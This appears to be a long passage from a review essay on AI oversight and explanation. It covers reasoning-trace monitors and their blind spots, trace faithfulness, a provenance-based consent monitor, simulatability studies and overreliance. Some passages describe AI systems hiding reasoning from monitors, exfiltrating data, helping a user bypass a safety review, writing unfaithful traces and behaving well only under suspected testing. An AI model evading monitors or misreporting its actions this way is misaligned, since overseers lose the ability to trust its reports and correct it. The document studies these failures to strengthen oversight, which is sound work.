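Even when the trace contains the information, a real monitor may miss it, and Anwar and colleagues attribute its shortfall to two sources of error. An information gap arises when the monitor can't predict from the trace what the model will do. For example, given "use the shortcut from before", it may fail to predict that the program will contain memorised test answers. An elicitation error arises when the monitor would misjudge the output even if given the exact output, perhaps because it doesn't treat memorised answers as cheating. The sum of the two errors limits how far the monitor's accuracy can fall below that of the best possible monitor.

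Information gaps and elicitation errors have different remedies. A monitor that understands the particular model better has a smaller information gap, and a copy of the model has none, because it predicts the output exactly as the original would. A more capable monitor, or one with clearer instructions, makes fewer elicitation errors. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to dominate for now, because current models are not very good at hiding messages in their reasoning. This analysis does not cover how well monitors perform in practice.

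Their measure of uplift is tied to a particular task, because accuracy counts a missed unsafe action and a false alarm as equally bad. By this measure, the warning sign in the approval example would give no uplift, even though it cut the overseer's losses by about two thirds. Of the 17 actions with the sign, 9 are safe, so a monitor maximizing accuracy would call every action safe, with or without the sign, and be right 90% of the time.

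Defining the property by the output also leaves out future behavior. The AI agent that lacked permission to delete its log reported its mistake honestly, so any property of that output is fine. The part of the trace that would alarm a safety engineer concerns what the agent might do next time, and the analysis would give that part no value unless the engineer defined *Y* over future outputs.

### When the overseer doesn't know what to ask

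The log illustrates a general difficulty for the task-based view. To calculate what an account is worth, someone has to list the possible states of the world beforehand, and the list will omit any problem nobody thought of. Suppose the overseer in the approval example cares about destroyed data, and an engineer trims the accounts until they contain little besides signs of destruction. If the agent starts copying customer records to an outside server, the trimmed accounts may look the same as before. They will also still score well on the task they were made for, so the overseer can't detect the problem from the score.

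Harding and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They assume a listener who already knows every variable that could matter and is unsure only of the variables' values and how they are related, but explanations are often most useful when they introduce a new variable. A regulator who has never thought of a postcode list needs that kind of explanation.

One reply is to plan for several tasks at once. Harding and colleagues let the explainer weight each possible task and add up the rewards. If Bob might equally be deciding whether to replace his roof or whether to move away from the drought, both causes are worth mentioning, provided he has time to hear them. A bank could do the same for the applicant, the officer and the regulator, and its explanation would then include the postcode again.

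One proposed stand-in for an explainer who can't list the tasks is the manipulation game. The listener picks one variable to change, without knowing the background conditions, and scores a point if the change alters the outcome. The best explanation leads to the best pick. Suppose a model refuses loan applicants who live in a listed postcode and have either a low income or too many missed payments. One applicant in ten lives in a listed postcode, three in ten have a low income and three in ten have missed too many payments, all independently of one another. Switching the postcode changes the decision for the 51% of applicants who have a low income or too many missed payments. Switching the income changes it only for the 7% who live in a listed postcode and haven't missed too many payments, and switching the missed payments also changes it for 7%. An explainer who doesn't know why someone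 is asking should therefore mention the postcode first.

This is a good result, but part of the original claim no longer holds. If the default for unknown tasks is to report whatever would most often change the outcome, then the kind of content Woodward recommended does have a general priority. The game also tests only whether the listener can change the stated outcome, so it would not reward a listener for learning that the agent had considered deleting the log.

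Anwar and colleagues offer another way to prepare for unknown questions. They train the model so that its trace reveals as much as possible about its output in general. The model earns more reward the more probable its output is given the trace that preceded it, compared with the output's average probability given other traces for the same prompt. Nobody has to specify which property of the output they are worried about. If training only adds information about the output to the trace, no property of the output becomes harder to detect and at least one becomes easier, but this isn't guaranteed because training might also remove information. In their experiments, more informative traces generally made monitors more accurate.

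The simplest reply is to keep the full record and write short accounts from it as questions come up. A perfectly rational user could do any task at least as well with the record as with a summary of it, so the record is always the better thing to store. An organisation that keeps the inputs, raw traces and a copy of the model is a little like van Fraassen's all-knowing being, in that it has the material for many answers but no explanation until someone asks a question. Keeping the record works well for investigating an incident, but it helps much less when an overseer approves actions one at a time, because the overseer sees only the short account and may never find a reason to open the record.

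Even for a known task, the overseer needs to know how accounts of unsafe actions differ from accounts of safe ones. The example's figures of 80% and 10% would have to come from past cases where someone had found out, without relying on the account, whether the action was safe. The figures would become unreliable if the agent learned to leave out the warning sign.

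## The case for keeping the account checkable

An overseer who has only an AI agent's account of its decision will not notice if the agent leaves out the worrying parts. Some researchers conclude that oversight should never rest on the system's own account alone. On this view, every statement in the account needs a link to evidence that the overseer can inspect, and the account should mark as unknown anything that nobody could establish.

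### Why a reasoning trace is not enough

A language model's reasoning trace looks like a ready-made account of its decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it doesn't count as an explanation until someone has checked it against the model. They set four conditions for a faithful trace:

- Causal relevance. The steps matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
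- Causal dependence. The answer comes from the written steps and not from something else, such as a hint in the prompt.
- Completeness. The trace discloses every critical cause, though not every computation.
- Soundness. The steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

The last condition fits awkwardly, because an honest record of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues say themselves that it isn't strict.

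Barez and colleagues expect traces to fail mainly because models compute in parallel but write one word after another. A model asked for the square root of 144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, work through a procedure and match the question to similar ones from its training. The trace describes one of these routes. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model may still answer 12, and Barez and colleagues would then count the step as causally irrelevant. That seems too harsh, because the step may have been one of several causes that were each enough to produce the answer, like the low income and the missed payments in the refused loan.

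Flawed traces are not all equally bad, and Barez and colleagues distinguish three faults by what an overseer can still conclude.

| Fault | Example | What the trace is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| The trace justifies an answer that came from elsewhere | A hint supplies the answer, and the model invents arithmetic that leads to it | Nothing, because it describes a process that did not produce the answer |
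| The model corrects an error without saying so | It calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then adds 13, the right length | The answer may be right, and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency |
| The trace omits a shortcut | Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 | It is useful once tests inside the model have confirmed it |

They describe traces with the third fault as incomplete but not false. This is lenient, because Claude claimed to have carried a 1 when it apparently hadn't.

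Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that much of the evidence against traces shows only that they are incomplete, because a trace that doesn't mention a hint doesn't necessarily misdescribe the reasoning. To test this, they sampled many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for two others. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, sampling more traces hardly raised that chance. The distinction between incomplete and inaccurate traces matters for deciding whether traces are worth keeping, but it does little to help an overseer, who normally sees one trace and can't tell what it omits.

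*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Models that write out their steps get more questions right, which is partly why people took the traces to be valid. But getting more answers right isn't evidence of how the model reached them. The paper applies the same criticism to tools that put a model's internal state into words. Researchers judge those tools by how well the state can be reconstructed from the words, which doesn't measure whether the words explain anything.

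### Answers that are cheap to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation only to the extent that it lets them verify that the recommendation is correct. The paper is about checking the answer, not the account of how the system reached it. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds, and it makes no difference how the AI found it.

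Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Finding a way to colour a large network with three colours, so that no two linked points match, can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once.

Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they allow such a check. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest, which may say the film was terrible. What the explanation needs to include also depends on the question. If an AI has to say which of three exits from a maze is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the chosen exit would be little help, but that the shortest paths to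 all three, including the two it rejected, would let people check the answer.

Fok and Weld's review lists 29 experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. In the other 24, no such gain could be credited to the explanation. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were known.

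By their standard, an unfaithful account can be good. They limit this claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging and audits, so they disagree with Barez and colleagues mostly about which task comes first. Someone looking for misconduct needs evidence of what the system did, whereas someone can check a proof by reading it.

### The invoice example

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects such evidence, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed that tool and that recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in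 the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

The ledger doesn't use the agent's description of its work. A separate recorder logs each call the agent makes to a tool, with its exact inputs and effects, and a tracker notes which files came from which. Write *L*(*z*) for the recorded ancestry of a file *z*. When the agent makes a new file *z′* from the inputs *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ, the tracker ensures that

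*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ),

so the new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it. Ancestry alone would be too blunt, because a file of totals also descends from the raw rows. The recorder therefore needs to capture the operation as well, so that the monitor can tell adding rows up from copying them.

Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the action's effect and returns one of three verdicts:

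1. If the record of the relevant files is incomplete, the verdict is unknown.
2. If the record is complete and the effect would break the user's policy, the verdict is violation.
3. Otherwise, the verdict is allowed.

The screen on which a person approves the action follows four design principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes "summary totals only" exactly as the user wrote it.
- Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, the file and the recipient as the recorder captured them, and the system checks again if any of these change after approval.
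- Compose the consequence. A statement above the buttons says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to make that judgement.
- Keep every claim checkable. The statement links to the recorded events behind it, which the reviewer can open, and missing evidence appears as missing.

A user study left it uncertain whether people decide better with the ledger than with a plain log of the same facts, but tests of the monitor gave clearer results. In 120 situations where the next action would have broken the policy, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms in 120 harmless situations. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 with the links between files and 48 without them.

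When the records had gaps, it caught only 51 of the 80. Blocking every "unknown" in those conditions also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

They also call the summary "a new point of trust", because a reviewer now depends on the monitor instead of the agent. Depending on the monitor is still an improvement if the agent can't alter the recorder, since engineers can test a recorder against known events. But a wrong summary that sounds certain could lead people to approve things they would otherwise have questioned.

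### Finding the decisions worth checking

The ledger can compare an action only with restrictions that someone has stated. Agents also make important choices that nobody gave instructions about, and a long task may contain too many for a user to review them all. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether monitors can pick out the decisions a user should verify and find the evidence for them. It has three sets of 100 software tasks:

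- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task document. The monitor has to find what the program does where the document is now silent, such as how it scores unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours of a program so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. One such change would be to accept answers with a similar meaning where the document demands an exact match.
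- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions with coding agents and stops each one just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to find the decision that caused the objection, such as a cleanup step that might delete saved data.

Sun and colleagues also tested a way of organising the record for the monitor. Fixed rules, without a language model, group the evidence into units such as a user's demand, the agent's action and its response. Each piece of evidence keeps a label and its original location. On the real sessions, this helped all eight models tested, but only slightly. The share of sessions in which a model cited at least one correct piece of evidence ranged from 34% to 55% without the method and from 37% to 61% with it.

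On SilentSwap, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher for locating the changed code with this method than with an older one (0.49 against 0.34), but slightly lower for understanding the change (0.16 against 0.18). So a monitor may link to the right line of code and still describe the decision incorrectly.

One worked case shows the value of reporting what nobody has established. A program's checks of an online service had all passed, but the only response in the records was a stored one that the program had reused. Prompted by the review, the agent told the user that the live connection remained unverified.

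### Do accurate systems need explanations?

Collecting all this evidence takes effort, and some philosophers think thorough testing is a better use of that effort. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a doctor can be justified in believing a medical AI's output because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow that process.

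Durán and Jongsma add that explanation tools need explaining themselves. A tool might produce a heat map of the parts of a photograph that led an AI to diagnose skin cancer. But the tool is another algorithm, so in their view the doctor has no reason to believe the map unless someone explains the tool as well. This objection only works against trusting heat maps without testing them. If the map highlights the edge of a mole, someone can cover the edge and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can hardly object to relying on a tool that passes many such tests, since that is their own standard. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

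Durán and Jongsma think that reliability can justify believing a diagnosis, but that a doctor still has to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) argues against the stronger claim that sufficiently accurate systems may be used without explanations even when the stakes are high. He points out that people usually make the final decision, so an accurate system can still lead to bad outcomes. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI's help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

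That result shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that the usual methods, such as importance scores, have done little to improve people's reliance on AI, and points to better results from explanations designed to make checking easier. Fok and Weld take much the same position.

His argument from accountability is stronger. A person who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning can't object properly without knowing what the reasoning was. An organisation also needs to know why a mistake happened to prevent it from recurring. When a Tesla mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess the reason, but most errors are harder to diagnose.

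Buijsman still accepts that there is no objection on grounds of outcomes to an opaque system that actually leads to better results. He recommends giving such systems roles in which people can still explain the final decision themselves. For example, a health insurer lets an AI approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Our bank could do the same. Its model would approve applicants with a good income and payment record, and a loan officer would decide every other case. The postcode list would then have no effect, unless the bank gave it to the officer.

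### When the evidence runs out

A record of events shows what an agent did but often not why. For the agent that lacked permission to delete its log, the record might show that it looked up its permissions, but an agent could do that for many innocent reasons. The record leaves out the agent's trace because the agent's own words can't be trusted, but the trace is the only place where the agent may have written down its intention. An overseer could keep both, with the trace labelled as the agent's unverified statement.

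Some decisions also have no correct answer to verify. Fok and Weld give loan applications as an example. Two applicants may look identical on paper, yet one repays and the other defaults, so no explanation could show at the time that refusing either was right. An auditor can still check the decision in other ways, such as by rerunning the application with a different postcode.

The bank's original account is a harder case for this view. "Income too low, payments missed" is easy to check, since the bank could accurately link each statement to a payslip or a missed bill. But the account would still omit the postcode, and checking an account's statements doesn't reveal what it leaves out. The ledger avoids this problem in the invoice example only because the user had specified what must not leave, so the monitor had something specific to look for.

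## Whether explanations help predict a model's other decisions

Someone who relied on the bank's explanation, "income too low, payments missed", would wrongly expect the model to refuse similar applicants with unlisted postcodes. This suggests a way to test the rival views about what an explanation should contain. If decisive factors or counterfactuals matter most, people who read explanations containing them should get better at predicting what the model does when its input changes.

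Researchers call how well an explanation helps people predict a model's other decisions its simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". Although that would be a silly policy, if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can work out which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer.

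### The test with and without the explanation

In the usual test, a predictor (a person or another language model) sees an input, the model's answer and a changed input, and guesses how the model will answer the changed input. After seeing the model's explanation of its original answer, the predictor guesses again. Researchers then run the model on the changed input and score both guesses.

Hase and Bansal used a before-and-after design like this in 2020 to find out which explanations helped people predict a model. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023, using changed questions written by other language models. They measured accuracy only with the explanation, so their scores include guesses that the predictor would have got right without it.

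Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract those guesses and then divide by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

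The loan model is small enough to calculate this score by hand. Seven kinds of applicant differ from ours in income, missed payments or postcode, and the predictor has to say whether the model refuses each of them outright. A predictor who hasn't seen the bank's account might guess that the model refuses all seven, which is right for two. One who reads the account, and takes it to mean that either a low income or missed payments leads to refusal, is right for four. The bank's account scores (4/7 − 2/7) / (5/7) = 0.4. The complete reason, "a listed postcode, and either a low income or missed payments", scores 1.

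The test ranks the two accounts correctly, but the one that omits the postcode list still scores fairly well. If the tester happened to use only applicants from listed postcodes, that account would also score 1.

### How much a model's own account helps

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answers. Each changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs of records. Five other language models predicted the tested models' answers for the changed inputs.

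Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The predictors could not have scored perfectly because models answer partly at random, but this randomness explains only some of the shortfall. For Gemma 3 27B, the best possible normalized gain was 91% and the actual gain was 35%.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanations help more than another model's. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain from explanations fell every time, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

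The drop is real but small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% with the models' own explanations to 31.7% with the substitutes, so nearly nine tenths of the benefit remained. Most of what the predictors learned must have been about how a sensible model would treat such a record, which they could have learned from any capable model's explanations. The substitutes also came from models explaining their own answers, not from outsiders who had studied the model in question.

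In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. They trained each model once on records of its own behaviour and once on records of the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This is mildly good news for an overseer, since a separate program might learn to explain a model without the overseer having to trust what the model reports.

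### Which content helps most

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation content in one test. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to 1,204 further questions. A feature attribution method picked out the sentences and words that had most influenced each original answer.

| What the predictor received | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
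|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Most influential sentence, with its top words | 8 to 9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Top evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | about 2 |
| Most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

A decisive factor can help a great deal in predicting a model's other decisions when it is given as a whole sentence, but may not help at all when it is given as a single word. Adding the words to the sentence made it less useful, and so did making the prose smoother.

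The large gain for reasoning traces should be interpreted with care. The "counterfactual" in this experiment is a different question about the same passage, which changes much more than a single fact. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the new question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The trace includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with that hint the predictor correctly expects the model to give no answer. But the predictor could have found the hint by reading the passage more carefully. Traces from one model also helped to predict the others. Llama's traces improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.

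Karvonen and colleagues used prompt changes that isolate a cause much better. Their automated investigator looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use, edits the prompt, and measures the effect over many runs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 runs, so the misleading names had caused it. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review because its instructions included a line about being "direct, honest, and bold".

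The researchers then gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could consult one of three tools that describe what is active inside the model under study. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly stated a cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

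This is fairly strong evidence against accounts that list what a model was processing. It doesn't count against accounts that name decisive factors, because one that identified the parameter names as the cause of Gemma's error would have supported the right prediction. But naming a factor is no use if the decision doesn't depend on it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations included confident, specific counterfactuals that were often false. These explanations helped weak predictors on new cases but misled strong ones.

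### When people do the predicting

The ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, and explanations written after the answer helped language models slightly more than reasoning traces did.

That experiment also included 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to questions altered in seven ways. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of roughly 15 correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be luck. Their average confidence rose much more with explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

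Results also depended on how the researchers altered the question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when they added a relevant fact, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 wrote the new question. Judging from the volunteers' notes, explanations seem to have helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and could mislead when they merely contained a persuasive detail. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

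The same kinds of explanation helped language models far more, by about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the models could leave questions unanswered. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is below chance, so some of its improvement presumably came from answering more often. On the questions that people also attempted, the model predictor's answers matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so results from model predictors are a poor guide to what human overseers will learn.

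Psychologists have tested counterfactuals on people more directly. In one experiment, 177 participants studied 16 decisions by an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive, or whether chemicals were safe to handle. Some read causal explanations, such as that a man was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach. Others read the matching counterfactual, that he would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Everyone then predicted 16 new decisions.

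Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted no better with them. Accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals; guessing would give 50% on either. The chemical cases had the same numbers and logic as the alcohol cases but unfamiliar labels, so people were relying heavily on what they already knew about drinking. A later experiment confirmed this. When it reversed all of the app's decisions, people did worse with alcohol than with chemicals.

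A different group of 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations when the outcome was good, but causal explanations worked better when it was bad. Perhaps it helped to mention the danger, as both "he would have been over the limit" and "he was over the limit because" do.

Both kinds of explanation named the same single factor, which may be why the difference was small. The advantage Woodward claims for counterfactuals comes from covering a range of "what if" questions, but a single sentence about a full stomach covers only one. The experiments had no group without explanations, so they can't show how much either kind helped.

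### Predictors that don't need the explanation

Language models can do well on these tests while largely ignoring the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how small classifiers would label texts, for example which profession a classifier would infer from a person's biography. They chose the texts so that the classifier mislabeled half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%.

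Predictors scored over 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They must therefore have been making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their guesses. Two explanation methods got the same score on a group of professions that included "dentist", although one described that label helpfully as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other described it as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty".

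Hiding the label names, so that the predictor sees "Class 0" instead of "surgeon", is one remedy, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates a different problem. They made a worthless explanation consisting only of the label's real name, and it beat every genuine method they tried because it revealed what "Class 0" meant. They recommend including a fake explanation of this kind in every such test and using more cases where the model makes mistakes.

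Good results on a narrow test may not carry over to other tests either. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning traces that make their answers easier to predict. Training improved the predictors' score by 35 points when the change to the question was removing a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, but by only 2 points when the change was more general, such as asking about the least instead of the most. Training also didn't help with cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. The models had apparently learned to report a particular kind of influence, which is useful if an overseer is worried about that kind.

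### Asking a model what would change its answer

Instead of using a predictor, an overseer could ask the model which change would have altered its answer. The overseer can easily check the model's response by making that change and running the model again in a new conversation.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested whether seven models could revise a problem so that their own answer would change to a given target. After Llama 3.1 70B solved a word problem about the weight of a box of sweets, the researchers told it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed one of the weights from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26 when it solved it afresh. On mathematics problems like this, most of the models gave the target answer to their revised problems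 less than 10% of the time. They did much better on most other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

A counterfactual should be small as well as effective. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They ran seven models on every possible combination of values in three simplified datasets with two to four features, so they knew exactly which effective change was the smallest.

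When asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it usually changed far more than necessary. In one task, OpenAI's o3 judged whether houses would sell for more than $1.5 million. When asked to alter a cheaper house so that it would qualify, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. That answer is true but almost useless, just as our loan applicant would learn little from hearing that the model would have approved a millionaire with a perfect record.

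When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would change the answer, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On the income dataset, the share of counterfactuals that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over all models and datasets, the models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, and no model found it in more than a third of cases on any dataset.

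The models that Mayne and colleagues tested seemed unable to predict their own decisions, and the researchers ruled out some simple explanations for this. The o3 model could compare distances perfectly, and rewording the prompt for Llama 3.3 70B barely moved the line between one answer and the other. In the reasoning traces the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote about the decision as if another system had made it.

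These are old models now, and newer results suggest that size helps with part of the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. About 4% of the smallest Llama model's edits to film reviews reversed its own verdict, compared with 89% of the largest's. The edits stayed fairly close to the original text, but nobody knows the smallest edit that would reverse a verdict on a film review, so this doesn't show that the larger models can identify the point at which their verdict changes. When a model first had to name the words behind its verdict, its edits looked more like what a human would choose, but they did not reliably reverse the verdict more often.

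For an overseer, a model's statement that some change would have altered its answer is a hypothesis worth testing. Relying on the statement without testing it is risky. The risk is greater for someone who plans to act on the number, such as a patient told to lower their blood pressure to 110, because the models have a poor record of identifying the smallest change that would alter their answers.

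### The case that matters may be missing

Every score in this section is an average, and averages can hide the decisions an overseer cares about most. In Mayne and colleagues' 2026 tests of 18 models, between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again choosing the option that killed the men. Nobody could have predicted that from the principle it gave. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average like theirs may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee about the worst case.

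Rare behaviour is even harder to test. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a thousand, and its explanation omits the trigger. Someone who relied on that explanation to predict the model's decisions could still be right 99.9% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the misbehaviour, and finding one would barely change the measured accuracy of the predictions. Testers can look for such inputs deliberately only if they have some idea of the trigger.

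The AI agent that lacked permission to delete its log is an example. The explanation "I report my mistakes" would correctly predict its behaviour in every test until someone gave it that permission.

As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, the tester has to run the model on the changed input to score a prediction, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the explanation. Overseers need explanations most when they can't run the experiment, for instance because they want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Good scores on cases that someone can check give overseers some reason to trust an explanation on cases that nobody can check. That reason is weaker if the model has something to gain by misreporting the cases that nobody can check, and Mayne and colleagues' tests gave the models no clear incentive to misreport anything.

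## Whether explanations help people catch an AI system's errors

An overseer who has to approve or reject a single output needs to notice if it is wrong, but doesn't need to predict the model's other decisions. An explanation helps overseers catch errors only if those who see it reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more correct ones.

Researchers therefore have to measure both how often people overturn a system's mistakes and how often they overturn its correct decisions. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 refusals by a model, of which 20 are mistakes. Without explanations, she overturns 8 of the mistakes and 4 of the correct refusals. If explanations lead her to overturn 14 mistakes and still only 4 correct refusals, she has become better at telling the two apart. If she overturns 14 mistakes but also 30 correct refusals, the explanations have mainly made her more suspicious.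 Explanations have more often had the opposite effect, called overreliance, in which people accept an AI system's output when it is wrong or unsuitable.

### Explanations that persuade

In early experiments, people often made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these improvements appeared only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together. In that situation, people do better just by agreeing with the AI more often, so anything that persuades them to agree will look helpful.

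The researchers ran their own experiments on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Later evidence on teamwork with AI in general is not much more encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This means that people often misjudged when to overrule the AI. It doesn't mean that the AI made people perform worse, since a team can fall short of the AI and still beat the unaided person.

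These results give little evidence about what an explanation should contain. The more recent experiments vary the content, and some test the proposals from earlier sections.

### Comparing the AI's choice with a likely human one

Miller objected that ordinary explanations give only the case for the system's choice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested an alternative on 628 people, who had to pick the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. For Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates. The one-sided explanation was that pilates suited her fitness, goals and liking for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build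 more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The popular choice came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on other people's answers. Some participants instead saw a comparison with a random exercise, or gave their own answer first and then read why the AI's was better. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 under their assigned condition, then five more alone to test what they had learned. The researchers adjusted the results for how well people did on the first five.

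| Explanation | Correct in the 14 tasks | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| One-sided | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

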